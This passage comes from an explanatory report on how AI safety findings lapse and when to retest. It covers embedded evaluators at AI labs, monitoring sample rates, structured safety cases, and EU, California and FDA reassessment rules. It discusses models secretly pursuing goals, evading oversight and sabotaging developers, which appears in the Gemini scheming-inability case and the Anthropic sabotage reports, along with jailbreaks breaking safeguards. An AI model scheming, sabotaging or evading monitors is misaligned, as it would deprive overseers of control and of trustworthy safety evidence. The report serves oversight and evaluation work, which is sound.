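| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and training snapshots, training data, monitoring systems, approved staff | Two reports on whether models try to undermine their developer's control | Confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion |
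| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Findings as the work progresses, though mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Snapshots, transcripts and monitoring records from one very large training run | Its assessment of misbehaviour in that run | Confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, and selected alignment tests | A report on released models only | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

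Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. OpenAI can ask its evaluators to delay publication, and Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix a problem before the public hears of it. Such a delay protects users during the repair, but they may meanwhile be relying on a finding that both OpenAI and the evaluator know is out of date.

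Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews, examined internal data and took no payment. In its first results from this work, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. If that is right, findings about what Anthropic's models can't do will go out of date sooner than they used to.

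METR also checked one of Anthropic's own safety findings. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review appeared on November 5, 16 weeks after July 15. A delay that long may not matter much when tracking a slow trend, but a broken filter needs to be found much sooner.

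METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose which of them depended on redacted material. But readers can't see that material, so if conditions change, they will have to rely on METR or Anthropic to reassess whether those conclusions still hold.

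The terms at OpenAI are tighter. Six Apollo Research staff will work there for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the conditions. OpenAI may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

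Transluce's embedded assessment at OpenAI is scheduled to last six weeks from early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce may request more access, that OpenAI will decide whether to grant it, and that Transluce will report any refusals. The full report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public may never learn that a safety finding about one of those models has lapsed.

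OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, and Transluce acknowledges that its own access falls short of that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff.

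Whether evaluators catch lapsed findings depends at least as much on the subject and length of their visits as on whom they can talk to. OpenAI's first assessments deal mainly with models in training and internal use, so they are unlikely to reveal that customers have found a new use for ChatGPT. A visit that ends after six weeks also produces a finding that can itself go out of date. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller follow-up assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

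### Missing data and late warnings

Privacy limits every method that depends on reading what people write. If a provider has promised some customers not to store their conversations, its samples leave those customers out. Suppose they account for 20% of traffic and the system fails on 0.5% of their requests, compared with 0.02% of everyone else's. The sample will show 0.02%, while the true overall rate is 0.116%, almost six times as high. Taking a larger sample from the remaining customers won't help. The provider could ask the excluded customers to run its tests themselves and send back only the totals.

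A developer knows even less about models that people run on their own machines. It has no traffic to sample, and it can't tell which filters or tools people have added or removed. Outsiders can still find new weaknesses in the weights by rerunning tests on a downloaded copy, as Mitra did with Gemma, but they can't test all the systems that people have built around those weights. The developer also can't force anyone to install a fix.

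Even on a hosted service, people may be harmed before anyone notices a failure. The number of failures likely to occur first depends on the share of traffic the developer checks. If a perfect judge checks 500 of a million daily requests (0.05%), users will have encountered about 6,000 failures (3/0.0005) by the time the judge has a 95% chance of having seen at least one. The failure rate affects how long this takes (six days at 0.1%, 60 days at 0.01%) but not the number of failures. To reduce that number to 30, the developer would have to check a tenth of its traffic.

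An imperfect judge can miss failures even if it reads every reply. If it recognises only half of the failures and its mistakes are independent, it has a 6% chance of missing all of the first four. That would be excellent performance for monitoring a chatbot that sometimes gets a recipe wrong. But if the failure is practical help with a weapon, a monitor that reads replies after the user has received them can prevent only later failures.

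## Safety cases that can be revised

When monitoring shows that a safety finding no longer holds, somebody has to work out which other conclusions depended on it. This is much easier if the developer has written down what each conclusion rests on. A safety case, or structured safety argument, is one way to record this.

### Claims, evidence and assumptions

A safety case starts with a claim about the system, such as "this model can't help anyone break into a bank". The evidence consists of test results, usage records or proofs. The argument is the reasoning from that evidence to the claim, and it depends on assumptions. Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a doubt that could overturn part of the argument.

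Google DeepMind published a compact example in 2025, which Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined from outside. Its main claim was that the model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. The argument had two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a model needs both stealth and situational awareness.
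2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them.

Stealth here means being as good at evading oversight as the most skilled people, and situational awareness means a model's understanding of its own circumstances. The first premise rested largely on the assumption that employees under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The evidence for the second was a set of tests. When Google DeepMind trains a new model, it has to repeat the tests, but it can keep the first premise if it was sound.

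*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to the UK nuclear industry, which formally adopted them in 1965. Regulators set goals, and operators had to argue that their own plants met them, which allowed for more differences between plants than a fixed list of rules. Safety cases later spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Operators were always supposed to keep the case current until the system went out of service, but they didn't always do so. In 2008 the safety engineer Tim Kelly criticised cases that had become "shelf-ware".

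Failing to update a safety case matters less for aircraft software, which stays frozen after certification, than for a chatbot. If the customer-service company changes something every week, it will have made about 30 changes between its March safety case and October. An ordinary document doesn't show which conclusions each change affects, so the company has to either redo the whole case every week or assume that the change doesn't matter.

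### Three designs

Cârlan and colleagues proposed a remedy in their 2024 paper "Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI", which Lee and colleagues summarise. Zhao presented a more automated framework in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Lee and colleagues' own template, from January 2026, includes a pattern for systems that keep changing.

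| Design | What it records | What it updates after a change | Who or what decides | Trial so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cârlan and colleagues | Claims linked to live measurements | Claims whose measurements have moved | Software and people together | A template for a cyber safety case |
| Zhao | Test results linked to the exact files tested | Everything that depends on the changed part | Software | An illustrative chatbot |
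| Lee and colleagues | Claims, arguments and evidence, with dates and versions | The comparison with the previous version, and the live measurements | People who approve the release | A government pilot, but not of the update pattern |

Cârlan and colleagues call the live measurements Safety Performance Indicators and put the arguments in a form that software can check. One indicator for the customer-service company might be the share of sampled replies that a judge labels harmful. If that share rose above an agreed limit, the claim about harmful replies would be reopened.

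Zhao's framework stores each test result as a record with six parts: the property tested, a plain description, the metric, the value, the evidence and the context. The evidence includes a digital fingerprint of the exact model or dataset. If someone changes the file, the fingerprint no longer matches, which shows that the old result came from a different version. Links between the records show which ones depend on which, so after a change the software recalculates only the results that depend on the changed part and reuses the rest.

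Zhao illustrates this with a chatbot that answers questions from a collection of documents. The original 8,000 documents have an accuracy score of 0.95, and the operator adds 2,000 that score 0.80. The software calculates a new score without running a new test:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92

This describes the collection correctly but may not match what users experience. If half of their questions concern the new documents, the documents they rely on have an average accuracy of only 0.875.

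Later in the example, the chatbot's error rate rises from 2% to 5% in a sample of 1,000 live answers. The policy alerts engineers when the rate exceeds 3% and automatically restores the previous version when it exceeds 4%. But Zhao suggests the errors rose because users had started to ask about topics the documents covered poorly. If so, the previous version might do no better. The sample is also consistent with a true rate between about 3.8% and 6.5%, so the true rate may not have exceeded 4%.

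In Lee and colleagues' pattern, the top claim is that the system remains acceptably safe after a particular update. The developer has to show that it followed its procedure for changes, that the new version is not significantly less safe than the last, and that live measurements are within limits set in advance. Lee and colleagues tried another part of their template on a pilot in which GPT-4o replaced one of two people who assess bids for government contracts.

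Comparing each version only with the one before it can miss a slow decline in safety. If ten updates each raise the failure rate by 20%, tests of ordinary size will probably miss every step, but the final rate will be about six times the original. A developer can avoid this by also comparing each version with the first one it approved.

### A customer-service agent with five claims

Suppose the customer-service company had written its March report as a safety case with five claims.

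| Claim | Assumptions | Evidence on March 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The assistant can't send customers' data to outsiders | It can send nothing except replies in the chat | A check of its permissions |
| 2. It gives harmful instructions in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary conversations | Model 4.0; filter F2 reads all output; customers behave as in February | 3,000 conversations without a failure |
| 3. No known jailbreak works on it | Model 4.0 and filter F2; the list of known jailbreaks is current | A test of every jailbreak on the list |
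| 4. It states the refund rules correctly at least 98% of the time | Model 4.0; the help pages are correct | 500 graded answers, of which 4 were wrong |
| 5. It can't pay a refund without staff approval | The payment software rejects unapproved refunds | Tests of the payment software |

The company then adds a tool that can send email to any address. Some weeks later, a researcher reports a new jailbreak.

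| Claim | After the email tool | After the new jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Customers' data | Reopens. Needs a limit on addresses and a test of that limit | Stands if ordinary code enforces the limit, but reopens if the model is merely told to respect it |
| 2. Harmful instructions | Stands for chat, reopens for email. Needs proof that F2 reads emails, and a sample of emails | Stands, unless ordinary customers start to use the jailbreak |
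| 3. Known jailbreaks | Reopens. Needs the old tests repeated with the tool connected | Reopens. Needs tests of the new jailbreak and altered copies of it |
| 4. Refund rules | Stands, according to the record | Stands |
| 5. Refund approval | Stands | Stands |

Claim 1 is now false as written, and more testing can't make it true. The company has to restrict the tool and make a narrower claim, for example that the assistant can email only the address on the customer's account. For claim 2, it should sample emails separately, because a random sample of all outputs would contain too few emails to learn much from.

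If the new jailbreak works, claim 3 is false until the company blocks it. If the jailbreak and its altered copies all fail, the claim still holds and now covers a longer list of jailbreaks. Either way, the company doesn't have to test the payment software again.

With the email tool, a stranger could also get the assistant to send fraudulent emails in the company's name. None of the five claims covers this risk, so no claim reopens, and the company needs to add a sixth. Claim 4 may also be less secure than it looks, because engineers connect the tool by adding a description of it to the model's standing instructions, which can change how the model behaves on other tasks. The company didn't list those instructions as an assumption, so the record still shows claim 4 as sound.

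### Objections and replies

If nobody records an assumption, software can't reopen the claims that depend on it when it stops being true. Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, listed the conditions under which its conclusions would also cover later models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the list left out the condition that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale. An earlier Anthropic report had included this condition, which matters because a Claude model might have more opportunities for sabotage at another developer than at Anthropic.

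Safety engineers reply that people should deliberately search for missing assumptions. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers work out how a system could cause harm before they read the developer's own analysis. Reviewers can then look for defeaters at every step and write counter-cases, which are arguments that the safety case doesn't justify using the system.

This method undermined the first premise of Google DeepMind's case. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it installed faulty code. Only the CrowdStrike outage passed the $1 billion threshold that Barrett and colleagues set for severe harm. Still, it showed that people under ordinary oversight could cause severe harm without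 stealth, so a model might not need stealth either. Google DeepMind could have repeated its stealth tests on every new model without discovering this problem.

Another objection to automatic approval is that it turns judgement into a score. A harmlessness score of 0.98 doesn't show whether the test measured the right thing. Barrett and colleagues graded their confidence in words rather than numbers, because numbers would have been highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main dispute was whether the test results would carry over to real use. The evidence gave "moderate" support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top-level stealth on Google DeepMind's tasks, but only "weak" support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment, a difference that automatic approval based only on the test score would not take into account.

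Zhao accepts that simple metrics can't answer some questions and proposes that a release should then also need a signed expert review. Software could also pass conflicting evidence to a person. Human review helps only if the experts have time to examine the evidence. If they have to sign something every week, they may start to approve releases out of habit, and the safety case becomes what safety engineers call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. Automatic blocking is easier to defend than automatic approval, because a mistaken block usually only delays a release.

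Developers also write these cases about their own systems, usually when they want to release them. Feakins and colleagues cite a critic, Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that in a proper safety case, developers collect evidence about risks throughout development instead of looking for a justification once the system is finished. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made during development, not merely because test flights don't crash.

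Outside review addresses the conflict of interest more directly. Barrett and colleagues tried to show that the system was not safe, to counter the developer's bias toward finding it safe. But six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months, and Google DeepMind's case was meant to cover only immediate successors within four months. A review that slow can't keep up with weekly changes. Outside review is better suited to the parts of a case that change slowly, such as the possible routes to harm and the developer's procedures, while software rechecks the measurements.

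### Published cases that changed

At least one leading developer, Anthropic, has published and later corrected documents of this kind. Its risk reports are less formal than a nuclear safety case, but they support their claims with arguments and evidence. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the risk of Anthropic's deployed models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions of their own was very low but not negligible.

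Anthropic revised its Opus 4.6 sabotage report between February 11 and March 3, 2026, in response to METR's comments. METR then dropped two objections it had rated significant and six minor ones. One of the significant objections was that the report traced dangerous goals mainly to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, although they could also arise in other stages of training. METR agreed with the overall conclusion before and after the revision, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Evidence from after release can therefore strengthen a safety case as well as weaken it.

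An automatic gate could miss problems like those in a survey from Anthropic's broader February 2026 risk report. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could, with modest improvements to its tools, replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported that none thought so. A gate that required zero positive answers would have accepted that result. But according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), five employees had first answered differently. After Anthropic followed up, four changed their answers, and the fifth never answered the question directly. The lowest probability respondents could choose was "<50%". METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the missing answer. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

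The April 7 version of Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, did not make clear how much of the monitoring system testers had attacked. Anthropic corrected the report on April 10, clarifying that testers had attacked one key component and not the full system.

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low" after discovering that its filters against biological weapons were off on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the February assessment had not considered those platforms as a source of risk. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), adds that the gap had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised the risk in the real world,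 partly because most of the conversations were short. It also concluded that other undiscovered problems of the same kind were now more likely.

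## When to test again

A safety case shows which tests to repeat after a change, but not how long a company can wait before testing again when it knows of no change. That depends on how quickly findings go out of date and how willing the company is to risk relying on an outdated one.

### Working out an interval

Suppose a finding that still holds is equally likely to lapse on any day, however old it is. If findings lapse at a constant rate λ, the chance that one still holds after a time T is e^(−λT). A company that accepts a chance ε that the finding has lapsed by the next test should choose T so that 1 − e^(−λT) = ε, which gives

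T = −ln(1 − ε) / λ

If several independent events can each make a finding lapse, their rates add up, because any one of them is enough. The inputs in this table are illustrative, not measurements.

| Cause | Illustrative assumption | Rate per month |
|---|---|---|
| New attacks | A half-life of six months | ln 2 / 6 = 0.116 |
| Model updates | One a month, each with a 5% chance of a safety regression | −ln 0.95 = 0.051 |
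| New tools and data sources | One every three months, each with a 10% chance of undermining the finding | −ln 0.9 / 3 = 0.035 |
| Total | | 0.202 |

Half-life here means the time new attacks would take to overturn half of a set of safeguard findings. The jailbreak half-life instead measures how long attacks keep working. Nobody appears to have measured the half-life of safeguard findings for a leading model.

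With ε at 10%, the interval is 0.105 / 0.202 = 0.52 months, or about 16 days. The chance that the finding has lapsed reaches 10% on the last day before the next test. On a random day between tests, it is about 5%.

If the company tests every update and every new tool before it goes live, only the attacks remain, and the interval grows to 0.105 / 0.116 = 0.91 months, or about 28 days. This assumes the tests catch every fault. If they catch 80%, the interval is about 24 days.

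| Accepted chance of a lapse | Interval with all three causes | Interval with attacks only |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5 days | 2.6 days |
| 5% | 8 days | 14 days |
| 10% | 16 days | 28 days |
| 20% | 34 days | 59 days |
| 50% | 3.4 months | 6 months |

### Triggers and calendars

A trigger is an event or threshold after which a safety finding must be tested again. For changes the company makes itself, triggers work much better than a fixed schedule. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o was in use for four to five days, and Grok's faulty update was live for 16 hours. A test every 16 days would have had about a 30% chance of falling within the first period and a 4% chance of falling within the second. A test before each update would have been early enough to catch both problems, provided it measured the right behaviour.

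Scheduled tests are for changes that nobody announces, such as a jailbreak that its finder keeps secret or a provider's silent edit to a filter. Some gradual changes can also trigger a test. In the earlier example of context drift, the company broke its promise once sensitive requests passed about 9% of traffic, so it could decide to test again at 5%. But to notice when the share reaches 5%, it has to measure it regularly, which also requires a schedule.

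The formula works poorly when the rate is not constant. Attackers pay most attention to a new model in its first weeks, and Amazon's researchers found their way past Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its release. Suppose a finding has a 30% chance of lapsing in the first month after release and a 5% chance in each later month. The average rate over the first year gives an interval of 42 days at ε = 10%. The right interval would be 9 days in the first month and about two months after that, so testing every 42 days would be too infrequent at the start and more frequent than necessary later.

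Uncertainty about the rate also makes the formula too optimistic. If the half-life is equally likely to be 2 months or 18 months, a company might use the average of 10 months and test every 46 days. Its real chance of a lapse by the next test would be 23%, not 10%, because a 2-month half-life adds far more risk than an 18-month one removes. A company that is unsure of its half-life should therefore plan for one near the short end of the range.

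### The EU code for general-purpose models

Some of the most detailed public rules on testing again are in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signing the code is voluntary, and developers who sign can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed all of it, and xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission can enforce the legal duties behind the code from August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

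*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, applies only to developers of the most advanced models. It sets out three kinds of reassessment.

| What the developer repeats | What prompts it | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter tests, such as automated ones | Trigger points that the developer chooses and justifies, based for example on time, training, user access or new tools | The developer decides |
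| A review of its safety framework | Reason to think that the framework, or the company's adherence to it, is no longer adequate | At least every 12 months after the model's release |
| The model report, with a full risk assessment | Reason to think that the argument for accepting the model's risks no longer holds | Before a deliberate change reaches the market, and otherwise within a "reasonable" time. Every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |

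In the model report, which goes to the EU's AI Office, the developer explains why it considers the risks acceptable. Before release, it must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold, and it must update the report if one of them occurs. Other grounds for an update include further training, additional tools, a larger computing budget for each task, new uses, and a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one. An advance in testing methods can also count. These grounds cover almost every kind of change that can make a safety finding go out of date. The developer does not have to repeat any part of an earlier assessment that still applies.

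The developer can skip the six-month update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report, if the developer will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one the developer has already assessed.

Under the first exception, a developer doesn't have to send a six-monthly update if its model stays the same while attackers improve, although a fixed schedule is most useful for catching this kind of lapse. The developer still has to monitor the model and update the report if it learns that its safeguards have become much weaker, but it may not learn this unless someone checks. With the illustrative half-life, half of all safeguard findings would lapse within six months even if nobody changed a model.

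The rules can also go out of date. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the code's chairs and vice-chairs recommended that the Commission review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, and allow emergency updates in rare cases.

### What the AI Act counts as a new system

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in certain products. Before selling one, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the law's requirements. Article 43 requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification".

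CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a modification is substantial if the first assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the law or changes the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example. CERRE is a think tank, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series that includes its 2026 paper.

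CERRE describes a shop that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the shop starts using it to judge current employees for promotion and adds analysis of video recordings, the change is probably substantial. But if the supplier replaces the language model inside the system with a newer version, CERRE considers the law unclear on whether the change is substantial, even when accuracy changes significantly. Such replacements are one of the most common reasons a safety finding goes out of date.

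Small updates can also add up to a substantial modification, even if none is substantial alone. CERRE suggests that regulators could check for this periodically, but warns that doing so would increase the burden on companies. An annual check would come far too late if each monthly update raised the failure rate by 20%, as in the earlier example of a slow decline.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the European Union's AI Act in July, postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Providers will need a plan for monitoring each high-risk system after its release, and the European Commission must publish guidance and a template for these plans by September 2, 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* gives August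 2026 as the start of the monitoring duty for some products, but the duty may have little effect until the rules that classify those products as high-risk apply.

Most systems on the market before those dates will come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes. Providers of other systems therefore have a reason to leave an old design alone. An old hiring tool could stay outside the rules for years, even if the people who use it and the jobs they use it for change completely.

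### California and the companies' own policies

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. They must also publish a report when they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

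California's SB 53 ties release reports to changes in the model, whereas the EU code ties updates to whether the argument for accepting the model's risks still holds. A new jailbreak could therefore require an updated report in the EU but not in California, unless the developer's own framework calls for one. SB 53 also lets each developer explain in its framework how it decides that a modification is substantial. The two sets of rules are still similar enough for one document to address both, as METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) tries to do.

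The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with such frameworks. Companies revise these frameworks often, so the table compares versions from specific dates, and later ones may differ.

| Framework | Regular reassessment | Events that call for reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 (February 2026) | A risk report every three to six months | The release of a model significantly more capable than those in the last report |
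| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | No fixed number of months for each model | A new frontier model, or a change such as a major new feature that makes the old reports inapplicable |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 (September 2025) | "Regular" tests, with no fixed number of months | Test scores that reach an alert threshold, or new evidence from attack tests |

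Anthropic's policy sets the clearest schedule for testing again, and OpenAI's has the clearest rule for when changes around an unchanged model require it. All three companies have signed the EU code, so its six-month rule is their common minimum in Europe, subject to the exceptions.

Google DeepMind's alert thresholds allow for the possibility that a model's abilities may grow between tests, which the interval formula ignores. The company sets each threshold low enough to give warning before a model could become dangerous. For example, if danger begins at a score of 50%, scores rise by 3 points a month and tests are three months apart, the threshold should be 41%. If tests were six months apart, it should be 32%.

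Under a voluntary accord with the White House, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start before they know what standards to apply. An annual auditor could check whether a company tests its updates, but would usually arrive too late to catch a particular failure. Evaluators with standing access to a company's systems are better placed to catch such failures.

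### Plans that approve changes in advance

If every improvement required a full new approval, companies would have a reason to delay repairs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced this problem with medical software that learns from new data. In 2022, Congress gave it explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application for each one.

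Under the FDA's guidance, the manufacturer has to write a plan that describes the changes it intends to make, specifies how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The device must keep its intended use. The manufacturer can't use the plan to release a change that falls outside it or fails its tests, and if that change is significant, it will usually need a new application.

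A plan for the customer-service company's filter might allow monthly retraining on new jailbreaks, as long as each new version catches at least 95% of a fresh set of attacks and wrongly blocks no more than 0.1% of harmless requests. A version that passed could go live the same day, but one that failed, or any update that also let the assistant give medical advice, would need a full review. The company would have decided what counts as a failure before it had a finished update it wanted to release.

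The AI Act similarly allows for planned changes. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial. But for most high-risk uses outside regulated products, including hiring and education, the European Commission's text lets providers carry out the assessment themselves, so a provider can approve its own list of permitted changes. CERRE points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. A very broad list could exempt almost any update, which is a good reason to have an outsider approve it, as the FDA does.

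Even a good plan can miss effects on other systems. In one of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses a model to estimate each patient's risk before surgery. One system uses the score to advise on anaesthetics, and another uses it to set alarms on the ward. The supplier updates the risk model under an approved plan, and its accuracy improves. But the scores now mean something slightly different, so the alarm system may get worse even though nobody has changed it. The hospital should also treat a change in one system's output as a trigger to test every system that uses that output.

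The FDA's approach shows that a regulator can allow frequent updates without approving each one from scratch. It would be harder to use for a general-purpose chatbot, because a medical device has a defined use and a chatbot has thousands. It also covers only changes that the manufacturer makes, so new attacks and new kinds of users still need separate tests.

### Cost, paperwork and false reassurance

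The cost of frequent testing depends on the test. Repeating Trajectory Labs' 74 hours of attacks on Fable 5.1 every 28 days would take about 960 hours a year, or roughly half of one person's working time. Repeating the bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours on the same schedule would take over 13,000 hours a year, or the full-time work of about seven people. A leading developer could easily pay for either, but a small company that builds on someone else's model could not.

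A company can weigh this cost against the harm from a lapsed finding. Let c be the cost of one test and L the cost of each month in which people rely on a lapsed finding. Testing costs c/T a month. If the interval is short, a finding has lapsed for about a fraction λT/2 of the time, which costs LλT/2 a month. The total is lowest when

T = √(2c / λL)

If a test costs $20,000 and harm is $100,000 a month, the best interval between tests is about eight weeks at the illustrative attack rate of 0.116. If harm is $1 million a month, the best interval is 18 days. Cutting the cost of a test to a quarter halves the interval, so companies should run cheaper automated tests much more often than tests by experts.

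Some companies object to reporting on a fixed schedule. The industry paper *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* criticised a draft of the EU code that expected companies to report every six months on whether their frameworks were adequate and whether they were following them. It called this "not risk-based" and warned that it would divert safety researchers to writing redundant documents. It argued for updates only after major shifts in a model's risk.

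The final code requires the framework review only once a year but keeps the six-month period for model reports, with exceptions. The objection is fair when a company has to rewrite a long document about a model that has hardly changed. But if updates depend only on major shifts, they will miss any shift that nobody notices. A better compromise is to test on a fixed schedule and write a long report only when the results have changed.

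A harder objection to routine tests is that they can reassure people while providing little evidence. The interval formula assumes that a clean test proves the finding still holds. Suppose each test detects only half of lapsed findings, and the company chose its interval to keep the risk of a lapse at 10%. After a long run of clean tests, the chance that the finding has lapsed by the end of an interval is 20%, twice what the company intended. If the company repeats a test that can't detect a particular kind of lapse at all, the chance grows with each interval and reaches 47% by the end of the sixth, even though every test was clean.

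A company can check whether a test can still detect a failing safeguard by running it on a private copy of the system with the safeguard deliberately weakened. If the test finds no problem there, a clean result on the real system means little. Changing the testers from time to time also helps, since a team that found nothing last time will probably try similar things again.

### Released weights and irreversible harm

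Testing again is useful only if somebody can act on the result. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't make them install a fix, so anyone who wants the unfixed version can keep it.

Safeguard findings about released weights have to hold for as long as people use the model. If such a finding has a half-life of six months, it has a 1.6% chance of still holding after three years. A developer should assume that its safeguards will fail and ask what the model could do without them. If the model could then help someone cause a catastrophe, no schedule of later tests will make its release safe.

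Findings about capability also need a margin, because better scaffolds and cheaper computing let people get more out of the same weights. In AISI's example of a hacking test, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about 5.4 percentage points. If the price of tokens halves every year, an attacker with a fixed amount of money could afford three more doublings after three years, which would add about 16 points. If a success rate of 20% would be unacceptable, the developer should release the weights only when the model scores below about 4%, and that limit should be even lower to allow for better scaffolds.

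Under the EU code, developers should include a safety margin to allow for improvements after the assessment and for people getting around safeguards. As one possible precaution, Samwald and colleagues suggest that the developer first run the model on its own computers for some months, watch how people use and attack it, and publish the weights only if the findings hold up.

Hosted models have the same problem when a single failure could do irreversible harm. With a six-month half-life, there is a 75% chance that new attacks will overturn a safeguard finding within a year, whether the company tests every month or every day. Testing daily instead of monthly only reduces the average time people rely on the lapsed finding, from about two weeks to half a day. That would greatly reduce the damage from an assistant that leaks emails, but half a day could be long enough for someone to get all the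 help they need with a weapon.

A single safeguard would need a half-life of about 69 years to have less than a 1% chance of lapsing within a year, which is not realistic. Developers can do better with several safeguards that fail for different reasons. If two independent safeguards each have a 10% chance of lapsing in 28 days, and the developer repairs any lapse at the next test, the chance that both lapse in the same interval at some point in the year is about 12%, compared with 75% for one safeguard. That is still too high for a catastrophic harm, so the developer also needs strong evidence before release that the model lacks the dangerous ability, or it needs to limit who can use the model.

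### A schedule

The schedule below is for a developer that runs a leading model on its own computers. In most rows, the evidence for testing at all is much stronger than the evidence for the exact interval.

| When | What to test | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | What the model can do without safeguards, and any harm that nobody could undo | Evidence: people keep old weights, and monitoring often finds failures only after users have met them |
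| Before each update, new tool or wider permission goes live | Every claim that depends on the changed part, with a short general test | Evidence: GPT-4o, Grok, the Gemma models and the Copilot flaws |
| Within a day of a credible jailbreak report or serious incident | The claims that the report contradicts, including with altered copies of the attack | Evidence for speed: the UK institute extended a narrow jailbreak in about two days. The one-day limit is judgement |
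| Every day | A fixed automated test of the whole live product | Evidence that silent changes happen. The daily interval is judgement, based on low cost |
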